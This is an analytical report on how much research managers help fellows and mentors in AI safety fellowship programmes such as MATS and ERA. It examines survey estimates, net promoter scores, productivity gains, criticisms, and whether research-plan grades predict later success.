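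It is hard to say how much of this was due to the manager, because the fellow considered the weekly meetings with the mentor central to the fellowship and also sought comments from outside experts and other fellows. The manager's clearest contribution was helping the fellow find a direction and a mentor, which is now a smaller part of a research manager's job at Pivotal.

Managers can also change what mentors do. In MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, one mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones because of feedback fellows had given the research manager. According to Rocket and colleagues, this mentor thought research management had improved the meetings by 25% to 50%. Another mentor heard about fellows' small doubts and dissatisfactions from the manager and dealt with them at the next meeting. Without the manager, this mentor would probably have noticed them much later or not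 at all. Neither mentor said whether the research improved as a result.

### The MATS survey

The fullest published evidence comes from surveys MATS ran for the same programme. Of the 63 fellows, 56 completed the final survey. MATS's published totals imply that about 15 mentors answered the questions on research management. All figures are respondents' own estimates.

| Question | Fellows' mean | Fellows' median | Mentors' mean | Mentors' median |
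|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood of recommending research management | 7.9/10 | 8/10 | 7.7/10 | Not given |
| Increase in what they accomplished | 14% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours | 21 | 10 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Grant they would have accepted instead | $1,711 | $1,000 | $5,900 | $3,000 |

MATS also used the answers on likelihood of recommending to calculate a net promoter score, a common measure of customer satisfaction. The score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it can range from −100 to +100. Answers of 7 and 8 count toward neither percentage, so a mean of 7.9 can produce a fairly modest score. Research management scored +23 among fellows and +7 among mentors. With about 15 mentors, +7 means that one more mentor answered 9 or 10 than answered 6 or below.

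The same fellows gave MATS as a whole a net promoter score of +74. The median fellow attributed a small portion of the programme's value to research management and a significant portion to mentorship, and 38% said mentorship was the most valuable part. Fellows therefore liked having a manager, but most did not consider it the main reason to attend.

Mentors also rated the value of time with their research manager against what they would otherwise have done. A 5 meant the two were about equally valuable, and a 10 meant time with the manager was at least ten times as valuable. The mean rating was 7.3. Every mentor who answered wanted a research manager again, and all but one wanted the same person.

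The grant question asked respondents what sum of money they would have valued as much as all their meetings with the manager. MATS took the question from Lynette Bye's 2020 review of the impact of her own coaching. The median fellow answered $1,000, about a fifth of the $4,800 monthly stipend. MATS suggested that mentors gave higher figures because they earned more than fellows, many of whom were students, or because they valued their productivity more highly. The higher figures do not show that mentors benefited more, and mentors reported gaining fewer hours than fellows did.

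### Testing the estimates

The fellows' answers are not very consistent. Ten 40-hour weeks make 400 hours, so 21 extra productive hours are about 5% more, well below the 14% gain in accomplishments that fellows reported. The medians differ by a larger factor, with 10 hours making up 2.5% of the total against a reported 10%. Many fellows probably worked more than 40 hours a week, which would widen the gap. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, written by someone who was a fellow in early 2026, estimates that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours each weekday and more at weekends. In a 60-hour week, the 21 hours would be only 3.5% more.

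Both answers could be right, because a fellow whose manager talks them out of a pointless experiment may work the same number of hours but accomplish more. However, MATS described the two questions as functionally similar, and fellows may have found it easier to give a round percentage than to work out how many hours they had saved. The 14% is best treated as the higher of two rough estimates.

At Holmes's later estimate of an hour and a half per fellow each week, a manager would spend 15 hours on each fellow over ten weeks. The average fellow gained only slightly more hours than that, and the median fellow gained fewer. If extra hours were the only benefit, research management would barely be worth the managers' time. Its value depends more on whether it leads to better decisions, prevents burnout or saves mentors' time. Some fellows and mentors reported no extra hours but still put a positive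 value on the meetings.

Daniel Filan made a more favourable calculation in the joint post by MATS's research managers. Fellows estimated that they accomplished 18% more because of research management, according to a later average he cited. If a manager supports six fellows, the gains add up to 108% of one fellow's work, or roughly one extra fellow. The total is 0.84 of a fellow with the 14% from winter 2023–24, and about 0.3 with the 5% implied by the hours. Filan thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the fellows' estimates could be taken at face value.

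Filan also assumes that a given percentage gain is worth the same for every fellow. MATS believes that a small number of very promising people account for most of its impact. If those fellows need a manager least, the total benefit is smaller than Filan's estimate. It would be larger if a manager kept one of them from giving up on a good project.

Averages may hide a few large effects. A fellow managed by Jeffrey Heninger commented on the joint post that research management had improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. This fellow had done several research projects before MATS and could imagine having been much more miserable and less productive without a manager. If one fellow in six doubled their output and the other five gained nothing, the average gain would be about 17%, close to Filan's figure. In the winter survey, the mean number of hours gained was twice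 the median, which is a milder version of this pattern.

An extra fellow also needs a mentor, whereas a manager can save mentors time. The mentors in the winter survey gained about 130 productive hours in total. At the median of two hours a week per fellow, they could have mentored six or seven more fellows for ten weeks if they had spent all of that time on mentoring. This is a small advantage in a cohort of 63.

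### No control group

MATS offered research management by default and had no control group, so fellows had to imagine how the same ten weeks would have gone without a manager. This is difficult, especially for people who have done little research. Comparing fellows who met their manager often with those who rarely did would not solve the problem, because fellows who are struggling may ask for more meetings.

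The estimates could be too high for several reasons. Fellows had often come to like their managers, and may have credited them with progress that came from the mentor, other fellows or growing experience. MATS ran the survey and also decided who received an extension, which may have made some fellows reluctant to criticise its staff. The estimates could also be too low, because fellows may never learn that a manager arranged something with the mentor or prevented a conflict.

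The missing replies matter less, because even if the seven fellows who did not complete the survey had gained nothing, the average increase in accomplishments would have been about 12% instead of 14%.

The previous cohort's results give more reason for caution. According to MATS's retrospective on its summer 2023 programme, when Scholar Support was still optional, fellows rated it 7.9/10. They estimated that it had given them 22 productive hours on average, and the median value was $750. In the next cohort, fellows gave research management the same rating and estimated almost the same number of hours, even though MATS had redesigned the service.

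The redesign may have mainly helped mentors, in which case fellows' answers would not show it. Or fellows may give similar answers about any friendly, competent person who meets them regularly. The summer figures make this second explanation more plausible. Fellows who used Scholar Support spent an average of only 3.4 hours in meetings during the whole programme, so if their answers were accurate, they gained more than six productive hours for each hour of meetings. That seems high as an average, although a good conversation can save someone a week.

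### Whether mentors could do the job

MATS also asked fellows how much of the research manager's value their mentor could have provided in the same extra time, and whether the mentor would have agreed to spend that time. Only 7% of the fellows, about four people, thought their mentor would probably or certainly have supported them better than the research manager did.

All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the research manager's value themselves. 57% said they probably would not have spent the time, 36% said they probably would have, and 7% said they almost certainly would have. So for a large minority of mentors, the manager partly replaced help that the fellow might have received anyway.

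Rocket and colleagues replied that fellows would first have had to ask. Mentors evaluate fellows when MATS decides who can continue, and outside funders may also ask mentors for their opinion. A fellow who admits to being stuck or asks for more help could therefore lose a good recommendation. Because MATS offers every fellow a research manager, seeing one does not suggest that anything is wrong. MATS added that willing mentors might do more good by spending that time on their own research, and that managers can support fellows in person when the mentor is remote.

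The point about hidden problems is convincing, and the mentor who switched to individual meetings is a good example. One fellow said the most useful thing about their manager was having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas and confusions. But the manager also reports to the mentor, and one mentor valued these updates because they might include something the fellow hadn't told them directly. Having the manager do both works only while fellows trust the manager to judge what to pass on.

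Managers also gave some help that a mentor usually wouldn't. One manager asked a fellow what was slowing them down, which led the fellow to realise that they were almost constantly short of sleep. Another helped resolve serious problems between members of a group. In one stream, fellows valued the manager's emotional support, especially for a colleague who was struggling. Such help may matter a great deal to the person who receives it but add little to the median effect.

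### Criticisms

The most common suggestion from mentors was that research managers should have more research experience. Only about six mentors said this, 40% of those who had a research manager, but MATS responded by making research experience a key factor in its next round of hiring. One mentor wanted the manager to ask more actively for feedback on fellows. Another said the manager could not answer their fellow's questions about the extension, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge of it.

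An experienced researcher working alone said they did not need a manager to stay on track. They valued the help with ideas for their research plan, but otherwise did not think the meetings were a good use of either person's time. This would make sense if managers mainly provide planning and accountability, which experienced researchers have often learned to handle themselves.

Fellows at ERA made similar criticisms in an anonymous survey after the 2023 programme. Most fellows replied, but ERA warned that the more critical ones might not have. Fellows rated research management highly overall, but ERA did not publish the ratings. Some thought their managers were too junior. ERA noted that junior managers can be experts in particular topics, and was unsure whether more senior people would have wanted the job.

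The fellow whose ambitions for the project differed from the manager's reported no major problems as a result. Another felt that their manager was not very invested in the project, apparently because the two had different worldviews or came from different cultures. ERA said this did not much reduce the fellow's satisfaction with the programme, but that it wanted to detect such mismatches earlier. However, a fellow can be satisfied with a programme and still produce weaker research than they would have with a more interested manager.

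ERA's fellows differed greatly in how valuable they found their managers. ERA thought the likely reasons were how involved the mentor was, how much the manager knew about the field, and how much support the fellow felt they needed. For some fellows, the manager's knowledge of the subject strongly shaped the project. This suggests that a programme-wide average is a poor guide to what a particular fellow should expect.

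### Evidence from later programmes

Fellows seem to benefit more from research managers when mentors are less involved. In its retrospective on the extension of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that fellows found research management more helpful than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to work more independently. By the end, 75% of the fellows had published their results in some form.

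This evidence is weaker than the winter survey's. Of the 36 fellows in the extension, 16 answered a survey towards the end and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months later. The main author, Henning Bartsch, is a research manager at MATS. Everyone in the extension had a research manager, so there is no way to tell how many fellows would have published without one.

The retrospective also describes failures. Some junior fellows, who had little experience of being managed, did not know how to use the service. Others wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody was overlooked. In one case, new fellows were extending the research of a former fellow they did not know. A manager who knew both projects could have introduced them early on with a single email, which could have saved the new fellows several weeks, far more than the average gain in the winter survey.

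In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, an early 2026 fellow found research managers "very surprisingly helpful" and saw them as life coaches with research specialisations. But the fellow credited mentors with the most precise feedback on the research. At weekly reviews, the mentors sometimes showed that an experiment that had taken a full day could never have worked. They also pushed the fellow to be faster and more ambitious.

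Alumni give managers a fairly small share of the credit for their later careers. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 former fellows and asked how the programme helped them. Thirteen named one-to-one support from MATS staff, while 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. Some respondents attended before MATS had research managers, and a manager may have helped a fellow gain skills or connections without being named.

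### Research plans as a measure of quality

If fellows' own estimates are unreliable, an independent score for their work would be a better test. MATS has reviewers grade the research plans that fellows write with their managers' help during the programme. In winter 2023–24, the median grade was 76 out of 100. The grades could show part of a manager's effect if fellows with more support wrote better plans and better plans led to better research.

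MATS (2026), an analysis of fellow selection dated May 10, 2026, tested whether the grades predict anything. It has no named author, but the writer was probably a member of MATS's staff or someone working closely with them. The analysis uses MATS's internal data and is written in the first person ("I" and "we"). One part, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, also mentions that someone called Sanyu re-ran some of the data.

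MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' rankings of fellows' research plans ("SRP/FRP" in the title) with mentors' rankings of the fellows. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| MATS cohort | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with having a publication | Correlation with number of publications |
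|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | +0.23 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 8 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Each comparison covered between 72 and 100 fellows. With samples of this size, only the +0.23 is large enough to suggest a real relationship, and it is still weak. The grades barely predict who goes on to publish. It was also too early to judge cohort 9, which finished in March 2026, because few papers would have appeared by May.

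The analysis suggests that reviewers may be judging how well a project would reduce risks from AI, while mentors care more about how well the fellow carries out research. It also suggests that the samples may be too small to reveal a modest relationship. Either way, a manager who helped a fellow get a higher grade would not necessarily have improved the research.

Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, but MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in ratings. The ratings can therefore show whether a mentor thought highly of a fellow, but not whether a manager improved the fellow's planning in particular. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, but MATS had introduced research management before cohort 6, so the steady ratings do not show whether it helped.

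MATS could run a better test by randomly choosing some streams to get more of a manager's time, then comparing these ratings between those streams and the rest. It could also vary the support within a stream, so that differences between mentors did not affect the comparison. But if fellows with the same mentor then had different managers, this would bring back one of the faults of Scholar Support.
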